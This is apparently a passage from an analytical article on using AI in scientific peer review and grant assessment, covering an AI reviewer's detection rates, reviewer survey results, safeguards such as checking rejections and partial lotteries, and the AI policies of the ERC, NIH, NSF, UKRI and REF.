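| Where the flaw was | Single prompt | Full system |
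|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The full system did better on every kind of flaw but still missed more than half of those concerning significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of them, so the system left some findings out of the final review. The test covered 783 altered papers and didn't measure how often the system criticised things that were fine.

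In a voluntary survey, authors and reviewers rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact, which are central to most scores.

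About 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, so most of the AI reviews got no response. The organisers were also evaluating their own system, using computing credits donated by OpenAI. Even so, reviewers' answers support using AI alongside people rather than instead of them. Of those who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

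Of the reviewers who responded, 14% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 56% disagreed. This is weak evidence that reviewers didn't defer to the AI, though people may not notice when something influences them. Because every paper got an AI review, the conference had no comparison group and couldn't measure the effect on decisions. A future trial could give AI reviews to a random half of the papers.

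The pilot also didn't test for proxies. An AI review without a score could still introduce a bias if it contained more objections to cautiously worded papers.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* suggests using machine scores to check human scores for bias. A large disagreement wouldn't show which score was wrong, but the funder could use it to identify applications that deserve another human reviewer.

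### Checking rejections

The la Caixa Foundation has two people check every rejection that its models propose. How much this protects applicants depends on how independent the checkers are. The share of good applications lost is

(share of good applications that the machine flags) × (share of those that the checkers also reject)

If the machine flags 10% of good applications and the checkers would reject 20% of those using only their own judgement, the funder loses 2% of its good applications. If the checkers defer to the machine and reject 60% of those flagged, it loses 6%. Nobody has measured deference directly in a funding programme. A funder could measure it by hiding the machine's verdict from the checkers for a random half of the applications.

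A funder also needs to know whether the machine and the checkers are both rejecting good applications. It can send a random sample of rejected applications to full review without telling the reviewers which they are. The sample has to be larger than one might expect, because a small one may contain no winners just by chance. Suppose a programme funds one application in twenty and sends 30 of its rejected applications to full review. Even if the machine had rejected applications at random, there would be about a 21% chance that none of the 30 would win.

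Reviewers' scores contain more information than the number of winners, so thirty applications would usually be enough to show that the rejected ones score half a standard deviation below the rest. The sample also gives developers new expert scores for the kind of work the machine rejects, so later models don't have to learn from the machine's own rejections.

Appeals shift the work of finding errors to applicants. An appeal can correct a clear mistake, such as a misread table, but it's a poor safeguard against proxies, because a single rejected applicant can't tell that an equally good proposal with bolder wording would have passed. The machine's explanation may not help, since ChatGPT's reports in the sociology experiments never seemed to reveal the bias the prompt had created. People who appeal may also be unusually confident or well supported by their universities, so corrections could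 favour them.

### Lotteries and golden tickets

A partial lottery keeps a funder from treating tiny differences in score as meaningful. The funder pays for the clearly best applications, rejects the clearly weakest and draws lots for the ones in between. Some funders, including the British Academy, already do this with applications that people have scored.

A lottery for applications near the cut-off doesn't necessarily reduce the total advantage from a small scoring bias. Suppose 100 applications in a large competition contain a phrase that adds 0.1 points to their scores, which would otherwise range evenly from 3.5 to 4.5. With a cut-off of 4.0, the bonus raises the number of winners among them from 50 to 60. If the funder instead draws lots for scores between 3.8 and 4.2, with a 50% chance for each, the expected number of winners still rises from 50 to 60, because the bonus moves some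 applications into the lottery and others above it, where they are certain to be funded.

The better argument for a lottery is that it lets the funder measure the effect of a grant, which an ordinary comparison of funded and unfunded researchers can't do. Chance decides who wins within the middle group, so the winners and losers should be similar in other ways, and the funder can compare them later to see what the grant achieved.

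The NSF plans to experiment with a different remedy for unusual proposals, called "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might not agree on (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). This could rescue proposals that human or machine reviewers would rate as weak because they don't resemble past successes. It only works if a proposal reaches a human reviewer, so it wouldn't help proposals that a machine had already rejected.

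### What the rules allow

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, forbids its reviewers to delegate any part of the assessment. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), they may not use AI, even a model on their own computer, to summarise a proposal instead of reading it, judge its novelty, draft a review or check whether their own review misses something important. They may use AI to search for information on the topic and polish the language of a review. They may also use a secure tool to expand their bullet points into paragraphs, provided it adds no new judgements.

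The NIH also bans generative AI from reviewers' critiques, but its original reason was confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* points out that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or keeps the data. Reviewers must certify that they will comply. The NIH (2026) restated the ban in May. It also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, partly because more applications are being written with AI, and won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

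The NSF's rule is narrower. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that the agency hasn't approved, again to protect confidentiality. Taylor (2023) reported in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* that the agency had approved none at the time. The notice still appears to be in force. Its wording would allow the NSF to approve a secure tool without abandoning the principle of confidentiality.

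One of the eight measures in UKRI's reforms, which began in October 2026, is "exploring the safe use of AI-assisted assessment". UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promises to keep human judgement "at the heart of every decision". Several of the other measures could reduce the workload without AI. They include wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to the same call assess one another's proposals, and a trial in which UKRI's own staff reject some applications early. UKRI wants to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031.

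ARPA-H, whose experts may receive AI summaries of proposals, promises applicants that it will disclose any such use in each call.

The final guidance for the next REF, REF 2029, allows AI in the assessment process only for internal administration. Universities have until November 2028 to make their submissions. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that a Research England official has since warned that the "social acceptability" of AI tools in the REF will be a large challenge. The REF after 2029 could be quite different. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Christopher Smith, Research England's incoming executive chair, called thinking about future evaluation a "critical priority" but didn't want it to undermine REF 2029.

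Restricting the REF panels' use of AI doesn't by itself stop universities from using it to choose what to submit. Some universities already use generative AI to assess the quality of research, according to *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*, a Research Information article on a report led by the University of Bristol. The report found widespread scepticism about this use and called for national oversight. If a university's tool undervalues research based on interviews, the university may not submit the best of that research to the REF panel.

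### Ban or regulate?

A strong argument for the ERC's position is that a reviewer who starts from a machine's draft may never form an independent opinion, in which case the funder pays for an expert's judgement but gets the machine's under the expert's name. Confidentiality is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because a funder can run a model on its own secure computers, as UKRI did for the study of ESRC and EPSRC applications.

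Bans on AI review are hard to enforce. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* cites a 2026 report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. Banned use is the hardest kind to check because the funder doesn't know which model a reviewer used, what the prompt was or how much of the review came from the model, so it can't test for a preference for confident wording or famous universities. Bans also prevent AI reviewers from catching technical errors that people miss.

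An official tool solves much of this, because the funder can test it, keep records and correct it. But every applicant then faces the same faults. Suppose three funders each wrongly reject 20% of strong applications. If their errors are independent, a strong application sent to all three has a 0.8% chance of being rejected every time. If all three use the same scorer and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%.

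Undeclared use has the same problem, since reviewers who secretly consult the same few commercial models also share those models' errors. Funders that adopt official tools could at least choose different ones and tell each other what their tests find, though this wouldn't remove the biases the models share. Removing those biases would require sending some applications in every round to people who haven't received any machine output.
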